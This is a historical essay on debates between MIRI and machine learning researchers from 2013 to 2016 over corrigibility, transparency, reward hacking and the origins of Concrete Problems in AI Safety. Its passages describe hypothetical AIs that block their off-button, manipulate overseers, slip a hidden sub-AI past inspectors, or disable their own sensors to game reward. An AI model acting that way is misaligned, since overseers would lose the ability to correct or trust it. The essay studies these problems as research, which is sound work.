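Steinhardt made a fuller case in a later essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in. A frequentist looks for procedures with guaranteed limits on their errors, whichever hypothesis is true. Steinhardt wrote that about two years earlier he had firmly held the Bayesian view, which Yudkowsky held. He most wanted readers to learn that some frequentist guarantees do not require independent data.

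He imagined someone who bets on horse races after seeing how many other people have bet. The bettor cannot be sure of winning, because the others may know nothing about horses. But there are methods that guarantee the bettor will do almost as well overall as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and an opponent is fixing the results. The gap between the bettor's losses and those of the best adviser is called regret. In a standard method, the bettor gives every adviser a weight, follows them in proportion to their weights, and cuts the weight of those who lose. If the loss on each race is between 0 and 1, the regret after *T* races with *N* advisers is at most

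√(*T* ln *N* / 2)

With a billion advisers, ln *N* is about 20.7. After 1,000 races the regret is at most 102, or 0.10 per race, and after 100,000 races it is at most 0.01 per race.

This shows that a statistical guarantee can hold even when the data do not all come from the same distribution. Yudkowsky replied in a brief comment that he had not examined this claim, and asked Steinhardt to explain how his favourite algorithm would deal with the AI that turns out to maximise smiles.

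The formula suggests why that would be hard. The guarantee allows a bettor to fall 102 units behind over 1,000 races, so it still holds if the bettor loses the maximum on any one of them. That is acceptable at a racecourse, where there is always another race, but not if a single loss could end humanity. The bettor also does only about as well as the best adviser, which doesn't help if no adviser would have avoided the disaster.

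### Learning what people want

Steinhardt asked why Yudkowsky thought a machine's values were more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but that nothing a machine observes will contradict an error in its utility function. Steinhardt accepted much of this. He said at the meeting that a machine cannot learn what to value from information about the world unless someone ties its values to a source of feedback. He drew a similar contrast between beliefs and values in his 2021 interview.

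He added that people were already working on that, and gave the example of inferring a driver's goals from their driving. This was inverse reinforcement learning, which was then thirteen years old, but Yudkowsky answered that he had "not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm". His answer is the clearest evidence in the transcript that Yudkowsky had not kept up with machine learning, because the method addresses a problem central to his own work.

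But he quickly saw its limits. The driving programs chose from possible rewards that programmers had listed in advance, and somebody had already sorted the road surface into smooth, bumpy and slippery. Yudkowsky said he would be very impressed by a program that came up with the idea of slipperiness on its own. As a harder test, he suggested having an AI that has never heard of video games watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wants to survive.

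Steinhardt thought this was a matter of forming concepts, which any powerful AI would have to do well. Yudkowsky distinguished between concepts that help to predict the world, which a machine would acquire anyway, and concepts that depend on values. His example was whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family had fought in court over removing her feeding tube, still counted as a person. Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky all believed that a machine could arrive at that concept naturally. Steinhardt also expected a machine that modelled people well to have a concept of what they really want, as one of perhaps a thousand concepts about them. He agreed that the machine would have no particular reason to act on that concept.

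### Amodei's vision module

Amodei drew most of his questions from machine perception, where programs learn to classify what they see and nobody can tell exactly how. He doubted that an AI using such methods would necessarily be dangerous. He asked Yudkowsky to suppose that in 10 or 20 years Google sells a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, built from neural networks or something similarly statistical. He then asked whether Yudkowsky would use it in a Friendly AI or would consider it already unsafe.

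Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use a learned module if its learning algorithm was well understood and it only reported on the world, without making decisions. He would be far more nervous about a mass of evolving programs that nobody understood, or a learned control system that steered the AI's own thinking. Very few existing algorithms were like that. "All the statistical machine learning stuff, fine," he said, although he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon. He objected to putting learned systems in charge of a powerful AI's decisions, not to machine learning in general.

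Amodei accepted the abstract part of MIRI's argument. He agreed that a paperclip maximiser was possible and thought the whole field would agree if someone explained it that way. His doubts were about how AI would develop in practice. He suggested that safety and competence might go together, because many of the AIs that could end the world might first fail by misunderstanding something about how it works. Yudkowsky replied that although an AI has to work to be safe, it can work without being safe.

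Amodei also looked for ways to keep people in control. For example, an AI might explain each step of a plan and wait for approval, or keep as little information as possible from one session to the next. He thought the real danger was an AI that considered people's reactions to it when making plans, so designers might prevent it from doing that. Yudkowsky compared such proposals to whack-a-mole. He said a capable system would have many separate reasons to manipulate people, and blocking one would leave the others.

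### Could people see inside the system?

Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to make an AI's internals transparent. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard transparency was and how much effort researchers would put into it.

To show how inspection might fail, Yudkowsky described an AI that designs a protein-making facility to cure malaria. The design includes a small second AI, labelled as something that makes the cure more efficient. The first AI hasn't hidden it, but the explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei replied that people could ask the first AI to predict what would happen with and without the second. The two predictions would eventually diverge, and somebody would notice. Yudkowsky answered that this would fail if, for example,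 someone had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead because they thought this made it safer.

They also disagreed about the history of the field. Yudkowsky said that researchers first find an algorithm that works and then try to understand it, and that they use it anyway if they can't. Steinhardt thought that finding an algorithm and understanding it went together, since nobody can debug a system without some idea of what it is doing. Yudkowsky recalled a hypothetical example he had come up with when Bostrom was writing about machine ethics. In it, a bank's program that was forbidden to consider an applicant's race might still discriminate by using something correlated with race. He had not expected this to come true, but said that something very similar had since happened.

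Yudkowsky then said that neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". AlexNet had won ImageNet a year earlier. Yudkowsky knew about deep belief networks, one of the newer kinds, but considered them different from the older networks. He said admirers of the older networks had liked not knowing how they worked. Steinhardt said deep belief networks were the same thing under a new name. The two agreed, though, that researchers now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals.

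### Would academics help?

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and wanted it to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. In Yudkowsky's experience, people who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not try to break them the way computer security experts would. Steinhardt said his adviser yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least some academics had the skill.

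Karnofsky and Amodei also objected to the evidence. They argued that if people had made poor suggestions because they did not take the subject seriously, those suggestions were no evidence of what they could do if they took it seriously. Karnofsky thought academics lacked "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing a problem for its importance. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be right but wanted to see it happen first. He could not picture a future in which everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had worked out how to build an ordinary one five years earlier.

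The argument confused Muehlhauser, because he spent much of his working life trying to interest academics. The dispute was partly about which academics MIRI should talk to. Karnofsky told MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt and the people he knew, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention.

Amodei also thought MIRI was presenting its problems the wrong way. He said that if it described a problem in plain English and explained why it mattered, academics would do the rest. Yudkowsky believed that MIRI had to make a problem precise first, which might be 50% or 80% of the work. According to the published summary, Steinhardt agreed with Amodei, but in the transcript Steinhardt told Yudkowsky, "I expect you to get more engagement if you do it your way". He explained that if MIRI did most of the research, other people could get an easy paper out of finishing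 it.

MIRI's main example of a precise problem was the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem in logic. It arises when a system tries to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Steinhardt had assumed MIRI was working on it because anyone building a safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said that it might never come up in a real AI, and that MIRI valued it because it was clear enough for other people to work on and offered a way to start studying reflection. He had said this many times and couldn't understand why it had not got through. Steinhardt was sympathetic and had argued with him before, so researchers with less interest in MIRI probably understood its work even less.

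Near the end, Yudkowsky asked Steinhardt to design an agent that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt proposed running any algorithm with an added rule that it must halt within 1,000 operations of receiving a certain signal. Yudkowsky said the rule was a fact about the computer, and that an intelligent agent would build itself another computer without it. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that gets as much utility as it can while always obeying the signal. He agreed that if such an agent wanted to build a tall stack of blocks, it would still put its hand in front of the button so that nobody could press it.

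The exchange gives some support to both sides of the argument about plain English. Steinhardt came to understand the problem from a spoken description, but it took a long conversation, and his first attempts to formalise it missed the point, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Steinhardt thought the full problem was important but that researchers should solve other problems first. MIRI worked on it anyway, which led to the paper on "corrigible" systems that Krueger quoted to his colleagues in Montreal.

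Steinhardt preferred to ask how an AI with unlimited computing power could find out which utility function it is supposed to adopt, a question he had heard from Christiano. Yudkowsky liked the question and suggested a version in which the AI learns people's values from their brains without gaining a reason to rewrite them. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues published a model of a similar problem in 2016, though nothing here suggests that they got the idea from this conversation.

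### The conversation of January 2014

MIRI recorded Steinhardt's second conversation, with Muehlhauser alone, on 21 January 2014. Muehlhauser blamed his trouble reaching researchers on "inferential distance", by which he meant that they had never encountered the arguments behind his conclusions. AI scientists would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit that they had not read anything on the question or thought about how fast research effort was growing.

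Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger obstacles. In MIRI's summary of the conversation, he said he disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on its website, including the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He said researchers could care about safety without accepting such claims, and that he thought the problem was really important without believing all of them himself. He would start the case for safety with the harm that badly engineered systems cause and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. He also found much of Yudkowsky's writing unclear, and better suited to winning converts than to persuading sceptical academics.

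Muehlhauser had already drafted a case along these lines, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked it because they feared it would lead researchers to do work of very little value. Based on MIRI's workshops, Muehlhauser also worried that researchers who treated MIRI's problems as interesting mathematics could work all day on something close to what MIRI wanted and still produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. By far the most progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

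Steinhardt advised finding a scale of problems that ran from the systems of the time to those of a few decades later, and working up it. He suggested turning what people want from a system into a formal specification, which was known to be very hard, and developing better tools for checking programs and for interpreting what learning systems do. Muehlhauser doubted that the scale was continuous, because people can test a self-driving car, switch it off and adjust it, but might not be able to do that with a self-improving AI.

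Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, asked how to persuade AI researchers that decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, was relevant to safety. Steinhardt said he didn't know, because he doubted it was relevant. Muehlhauser was also unsure of decision theory's value. He thought program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a specification, might be more useful, and Steinhardt agreed.

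### What MIRI did next

MIRI's main research did not change. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's theoretical research on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy described Agent Foundations as MIRI's primary focus up to then. MIRI had also published a machine learning research agenda by then.

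Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought Agent Foundations had limited potential to reduce the risks compared with other research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), there was a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Steinhardt had told MIRI something similar, but the consensus may not be an independent judgement, because he and Amodei both advised Open Philanthropy.

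MIRI's critics did not persuade it to drop its research. Open Philanthropy, which they advised, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", partly because MIRI had been early to describe the value alignment problem. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant it had received. A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) increased its support to $3.75 million over three years.

The participants still disagreed in January 2014, less than three months after the meeting, when Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that they did "not see eye to eye on AI", according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*. Amodei took up safety research elsewhere, and by July 2017 he was at OpenAI. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, and that people could do it like any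 other machine learning research. This is close to the approach Steinhardt had recommended to Muehlhauser.

MIRI eventually gave up its plan to build a Friendly AI itself. A later LessWrong post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, attributes this mainly to new evidence of how hard alignment was. Its author, who opposed the plan in old debates with Yudkowsky, still considers it a mistake. That judgment concerns the plan as a whole and does not settle whether Steinhardt or Yudkowsky was right about statistical guarantees. No recent work seems to compare their positions with later developments.

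### Contact with whom?

The meeting supports the engagement reading because MIRI's leaders were discussing neural networks, learned perception and reward inference with informed critics in 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. They also published a record in which Yudkowsky appears not to know about important work in machine learning. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary. When Yudkowsky felt that it expressed his views badly, Steinhardt left his own statements unchanged and added Yudkowsky's replies. The list of twelve is incomplete because the participants removed a couple of points whose wording they could not agree on, but MIRI did not use it to make its critics look foolish.

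Yudkowsky had an answer to most of the objections, and some of his answers were good, so the fact that MIRI carried on with its research does not show that it failed to engage. But the episode does fail the test of whether the community changed its work in response, at least for MIRI's main programme.

The meeting supports the outsider reading less than it might seem to, because Steinhardt and Amodei were not outsiders. MIRI already counted both as effective altruists, and Amodei had helped to host the 2008 meetup. For the same reason, the meeting is limited evidence for the engagement reading. Steinhardt was a graduate student and Amodei a biophysicist, and they attended because Karnofsky, who knew them both, had asked for the meeting. MIRI had not gone to a machine learning department and persuaded anyone. Karnofsky told MIRI to spend more time with the people Steinhardt knew, so it was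 probably not already doing so.

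## Did these researchers change what the AI risk community worked on?

These researchers changed some of what the AI risk community worked on. The Future of Humanity Institute hired Owain Evans in 2015, gaining a line of research that used computer models and human subjects. MIRI promised more contact with academics and drew up a machine learning agenda, but theory remained its main work. More ideas passed from the risk community to researchers in AI and machine learning, who in 2015 and 2016 took up several of its problems and restated them as questions about ordinary software and robots.

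### MIRI's problems in the 2015 research priorities

The open letter of January 2015 came with a longer document of the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark. It divided the technical research into four areas: verification (whether the system was built correctly), validity (whether it was the right system to build), security (tampering by outsiders), and control (what people can do once they find that they built it wrong).

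As part of long-term research on control, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being shut down or altered. They start from Omohundro's point about self-preservation and suggest designing utility functions or decision processes that give a system no reason to avoid a shutdown. They say that both theoretical and practical work on the subject "appears tractable and useful". The MIRI paper they cite reaches a gloomier conclusion, which Krueger quoted to his colleagues in Montreal.

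The same part covers other MIRI subjects. Its verification section describes the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky had discussed with Steinhardt in 2013. Its validity section covers how an agent should reason about a world that includes it, and how it should handle uncertainty about the results of calculations it hasn't done. The document cites at least seven MIRI papers and states that new research could "extend or critique existing approaches" begun by groups such as MIRI.

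MIRI's problems therefore appeared in a document signed by Russell, the field's best-known textbook author, and attached to a letter with over 8,000 signatures. This is good evidence for the engagement reading, but Dewey belonged to the AI risk community and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser gave feedback on the text. They may have had more to do with including MIRI's problems than Russell did.

The document also says very little about deep learning. Its main discussion of machine learning concerns statistical guarantees, which state how many examples a program needs before its error is probably small. In a standard version, the program chooses from *N* possible rules and finds one that fits *m* independent examples perfectly. The rule's error is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

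*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a program with 1,000 possible rules, and with ε and δ both set at 1%, about 1,150 examples are enough. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the same formula gives about 2.2 billion examples. Researchers were training useful networks on far fewer, so guarantees of this kind provided almost no information about those networks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark acknowledged that such bounds mostly covered unrealistic settings and could require "prohibitively large sample sizes". Their only comment on neural networks was that there had been some work on verifying them. Russell's decision to take up MIRI's problems shows contact between the community and the older, statistical side of the field, but it is little evidence of contact with deep learning.

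### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Deep learning researchers joined in with a paper of June 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. The other two authors were Steinhardt and Christiano. Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

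- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish cleaning.
- Reward hacking: it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it needs to know which stray objects people want to keep, but it cannot ask about every one.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
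- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office and repeats them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Side effects are the problem Russell described in 2014, in which a system sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but cannot list everything a robot might damage, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the world. The simplest is *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. This fails because the room also changes without the robot's help, and a robot given this penalty would try to stop people from moving the chairs. A better penalty compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

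Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the most information the robot's actions could carry about what happens next. A button that cuts off power to a million houses scores only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A person writing down everything the robot does would raise the score much further, though the effect on the world is trivial. A robot with this penalty might even break a vase so that it could no longer break it later. They still found the measure encouraging, because it showed that a simple formula could capture a very general notion of influence.

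Distributional shift is closer to the argument between Steinhardt and Yudkowsky about how much a thousand successful tests can show. Suppose that 90% of a speech program's training recordings are quiet and 10% are noisy, and that it gets 2% of words wrong in the quiet ones and 30% in the noisy ones. Its overall error is 4.8%. If half the recordings it meets in use are noisy, the error rises to 16%. A statistician can predict this by weighting each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀(*x*) is how common that kind of input was in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use. The weights are 0.5/0.9 for quiet recordings and 0.5/0.1 for noisy ones, and

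(0.5/0.9) × 0.9 × 2% + (0.5/0.1) × 0.1 × 30% = 16%

If the training data had contained no noisy recordings, the second weight would require dividing by zero, and the method could not predict anything about such recordings. This is a statistical version of Yudkowsky's objection. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which Amodei and colleagues called a very strong and untestable assumption. They worried that it could lead to unnoticed failures. Like Yudkowsky, they thought success in training was a poor guide to new conditions, but they proposed to deal with this through better statistics and experiments. They may not have got the problem from him, since machine learning already had a large literature on it.

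Amodei and colleagues avoided the AI risk community's usual way of arguing for its concerns. They wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that such scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah, announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper still included the long-term concern. Amodei and colleagues said that larger accidents were harder to judge than small ones, and they wanted an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

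### What the reference list shows

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists 170 references. In a section on related efforts, Amodei and colleagues describe a "futurist community" worried about the long-term effects of AI, and credit four works to the Future of Humanity Institute and five to MIRI. Six more of the references have an author from one of the two institutes: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a chapter by Yudkowsky, a paper by Dewey, the 2015 research priorities that Dewey wrote with Russell and Tegmark, and two pieces by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, one written with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind.

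| Works in the reference list | Number | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to the Future of Humanity Institute | 4 | 2.4% |
| Credited to MIRI | 5 | 2.9% |
| Others with an author from either institute | 6 | 3.5% |
| Total | 15 | 8.8% |

A 9% share is not small for two institutes whose combined budget was a few million dollars, in a paper that also reviewed decades of work on statistics and control. The placement of the citations is more revealing. Only four of the 15 works appear in the sections on the five problems, and Armstrong or Dewey wrote or co-wrote each of them. The five papers credited to MIRI are cited together, once each, in the paragraph on futurists. Amodei and colleagues say there that MIRI had studied a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level", and that this work had "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning".

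The count misses some of the community's influence. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests making an agent indifferent to certain variables, so that it gains nothing by manipulating them. It cites no source for this idea, although elsewhere it cites Armstrong's 2010 report *Utility indifference*, one of four works it credits to his institute. Its discussion of oversight draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, who had worked with MIRI but was left out of the count because he was a student at Berkeley. The acknowledgements list Krueger and Viktoriya Krakovna for detailed feedback, and Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's Jessica Taylor for discussions.

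The citation count can also overstate the influence. Academics cite related work out of courtesy, and a reference in a list of other groups does not show that anyone used it. On this evidence, the Future of Humanity Institute contributed some technical ideas to the paper, while MIRI contributed mainly through conversation and by raising the subject early.

Two later works give different views of what the paper achieved. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a personal blog post from 2018, describes a communication gap between MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute on one side and machine learning researchers on the other, and lists *Concrete Problems* among the first work to bridge it. This account fits the outsider reading, because it credits people inside machine learning with closing the gap, but half of the paper's authors had been talking to the AI risk community for years. Raji and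 Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matched three of the paper's problems to real cases and looked for difficulties that its framework did not address. Their criticism suggests that a problem can be concrete enough to study in a laboratory and still leave out much of what goes wrong outside it.

### Steinhardt's 2015 essay

Amodei and colleagues said that parts of *Concrete Problems* were inspired by Christiano's blog and by an essay Steinhardt posted on his own blog on 24 June 2015, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. In the essay, Steinhardt introduced himself as a doctoral student in machine learning and said he hoped to encourage other researchers to set out their own views. He noted that Russell, Musk, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had been discussing the risks of AI, and that there was now $10 million for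 research on them.

He began by distinguishing three terms that people tended to confuse. He used "AI" to mean technology that performs tasks with little or no human guidance. "Advanced AI" performs tasks more complex and general than AI could then perform. "Highly capable AI" outperforms people in all or nearly all areas. The distinction matters because someone can doubt that highly capable AI is near and still worry about advanced AI.

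The essay then treats some of the challenges as ordinary engineering and others as extraordinary engineering, and turns to near-term research that serves long-term goals. This follows his 2014 advice to Muehlhauser to find problems that affect both present systems and those of a few decades later. In the essay, though, he addressed other AI researchers instead of MIRI. Its clearest effect was on *Concrete Problems*, a paper by and for people in machine learning, so the essay is weak evidence that he changed the AI risk community's research.

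### Learning from people who make mistakes

Evans is a better example, because he took his methods with him when he joined the Future of Humanity Institute. In December 2015 he and two Stanford researchers, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, published *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. It was on the subject of his thesis, how to infer what people want when they don't act in their own best interests. The paper gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that treats people's mistakes as random noise will infer that this person values smoking.

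The paper deals with two kinds of systematic mistake. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open, and they may make plans they later abandon. The paper models the abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. A larger *k* means a more impatient person.

Suppose *k* is 1 and a woman is walking to a vegetarian café, where a meal is worth 18 to her. She passes a doughnut shop on the way, where a doughnut is worth 10. At the start, the shop is 10 steps away and the café is 13, so a doughnut counts for 10/11, or 0.91, and the meal for 18/14, or 1.29. She sets off for the café. When the shop is one step away and the café is four, a doughnut counts for 10/2, or 5, and the meal for 18/5, or 3.6. She buys a doughnut, although she would have got more from the meal.

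Evans and colleagues call a person like this naive because she did not foresee that she would change her mind. A sophisticated person does foresee it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A program built to assume that people take the shortest path to the best restaurant would classify both people's behaviour as irrational.

The program considers many possible people. Each has a set of beliefs, a value for every restaurant, a level of impatience, an amount of random error, and a type: naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. For each possible person it calculates how likely the observed walk would be, and multiplies this by how plausible that person seemed beforehand. This is Bayes' rule:

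P(person | walk) ∝ P(walk | person) × P(person)

The program gives a probability for every combination. If someone walks past a closed noodle shop before reaching the café, it allows both that they were avoiding doughnuts and that they wanted noodles but didn't know the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated explanations of the walks, knowing that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew. They and the program agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above impatience as explanations.

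The third experiment was the hardest test of the idea. Fifty people saw someone choose the doughnut chain twice and the café once, then judged which the walker really preferred. The program gave the café a probability of 59%, whereas a program that didn't account for impatience would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. Among the human judges, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The two figures are close, but the margin includes an even split. The result therefore shows that people don't simply go by the most frequent choice, but it doesn't show that they clearly favour the café. Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that the program is right about what anyone wants. Evans and colleagues said that later research should look for a better standard and more realistic settings than a small grid of streets.

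*Concrete Problems* lists Evans's paper first among the works it credits to the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper included an experiment with human subjects and a working program, whereas the institute was known for philosophical arguments. Its method came from the cognitive science and probabilistic programming that Evans had learned at MIT. His arrival changed the work of part of the community, though he had been close to it since at least 2008. The program contained no neural network, so the paper does not show that the institute was engaging with deep learning.

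### The 2015 grants

The paper by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy described the institute's 2015 programme as the first set of grant opportunities explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI risk. Russell received a grant for a project on how AI systems can learn from observation, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk-backed Group Awards Millions in Grants to Keep Us Safe*. Christiano acknowledged one in *Concrete Problems*, and Steinhardt also received one.

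One Future of Life Institute summary closely matches Christiano's writing on oversight. It proposes a system that does what a human operator would have done if involved. This might be as safe as human control without being as slow, but the system must predict the operator correctly, and the operator must be able to judge work too complex to follow unaided.

The same programme funded researchers on both sides of the argument about proof-based methods. One group, whose project matches MIRI's own research, planned to develop simple models of corrigible agents, which it compared to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's first rough model of a multistage rocket, from 1903. Another grant went to IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory that wanted to replace proof-based methods. IDSIA argued in its proposal that proofs about self-modifying machines depend on idealised assumptions and run into the Löbian obstacle. It preferred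 machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep those that work in practice.

The grants were to last up to three years, and most projects were due to start by September 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015). The grants increased the amount of research and brought in people with no earlier link to the community. Evans, Christiano, Steinhardt and Russell were already working on the subject or arguing about it, so the money supported their interest but was not its source.

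### What MIRI changed

Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015 and answered questions from effective altruists online the following week. In that discussion, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) wrote that the biggest change from Muehlhauser's time would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He measured MIRI's success partly by its papers in prestigious journals and conferences, and by how many people outside MIRI had produced a technical result. He also wanted MIRI to rely less on its own theories about how to succeed and more on advice from people who had succeeded at something similar.

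Soares's research goals were much less conventional. The main one for the next five years was to understand, in theory, how to build a Friendly AI given unlimited computing power. Soares said that even with such a computer, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a simple goal like making as much diamond as possible. He planned to take this research to more academics, which is different from letting them choose the research. He again presented MIRI's own research problems, including the one about switching a machine off, in a later talk at Google that MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

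Soares did not say that Steinhardt or Amodei had prompted the change. He explained it by saying that he had opportunities that had not existed a year earlier, and he thought Muehlhauser would probably have made the same change. He attributed the wave of interest in AI to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference. The critic he mentioned was Karnofsky, who had written a critique of the institute in 2012.

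MIRI's machine learning agenda of 2016 was a bigger step because it concerned the research itself. It covered how to keep learning systems in line with their operators' interests as the systems became more capable and independent. Its lead author was Jessica Taylor, whom Soares had announced in 2015 as MIRI's next researcher. The agenda seems to have lasted only about a year, because it depended on a few people, and Taylor and a co-author left MIRI in 2017. MIRI had only three researchers in mid-2015, so hiring one person could change its direction, and that person's departure could reverse the change. Even in 2016, all five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed came from Agent Foundations.

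### Does theory last?

In 2022, some safety researchers who wanted a more practical approach argued that theoretical work like MIRI's was a poor way to influence machine learning. Their main example was computer vision. In the 1980s many very able people treated it as applied mathematics, but the methods that eventually worked came from tinkering with large networks, and nobody could fully explain them even afterwards. They also argued that advances in deep learning repeatedly make earlier techniques obsolete. They said someone worried about safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that was still useful in 2022, but could have built lasting datasets or trained students who would by then be professors.

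Soares had already answered a similar objection in 2015, when someone asked how MIRI could do relevant research with no advanced AI to test it on. He compared MIRI to Andrey Kolmogorov, the mathematician who put probability theory on a formal basis. Soares argued that nobody could have asked Kolmogorov for the chance that his theory would be useful until he had worked out what "chance" meant. He also said that researchers can get feedback from theory itself. For example, Armstrong had proposed a formal design for an agent that is indifferent to having its goals changed, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had proved that such an agent would give in to blackmail.

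He also conceded that the research might not matter, for example if MIRI needed the theory but did not finish it in time, or if people built a safe AI without understanding why it was safe. He did not think the second possibility likely enough "to bet the universe on". The example of computer vision does not answer that point, because engineers could test vision programs on millions of labelled pictures and throw away the failures, whereas the community was worried about machines whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. The practical camp has the stronger case on timing, because a theory finished after the machines are built cannot help to design them.

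Their argument also casts doubt on work outside MIRI. They expected the next upheaval to come in reinforcement learning, the setting for much of *Concrete Problems* and for the cooperative games of Russell's group. They also warned that some simplified grid worlds, like the one Evans used, leave out too much to be informative. If they are right, the people who entered the field from 2013 to 2015 may be a more lasting result than any paper or agenda from those years.

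By 2021 Steinhardt was at Berkeley, where he wrote a new research programme, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and his old co-author Schulman. The paper proposed research on making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the dangers of how people deploy them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) still cites both the 2015 research priorities and *Concrete Problems* (2016).

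## Did the AI risk community present them as its own?

The AI risk community mostly did not present these researchers as its own. It usually cited Russell and other senior researchers as independent experts who agreed with it. It described Steinhardt and Amodei as effective altruists, which was reasonable by then. The most doubtful claim came from a supporter who said Russell was on MIRI's advisory board, although Russell's own web page listed only the boards of CSER and FLI. When supporters overstated their case, they mostly exaggerated how much the experts agreed with them.

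### The list of May 2015

The best-documented case of the community citing AI researchers in its support is *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in May 2015. Alexander had been interested in AI risk since about 2007 and counted himself among the cause's supporters. He recalled that people at first told supporters to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had expressed concern, he wrote, "we came back", and people then objected that no real expert in AI was worried.

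Alexander was answering three articles. *Popular Science* had reported that people who build AI systems did not fear superintelligence. Fusion had published the interview in which Ng dismissed the concern. Ramez Naam, writing on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, had pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and asked what actual researchers thought. Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, chiefly Ng and Yann LeCun, and offered his own list.

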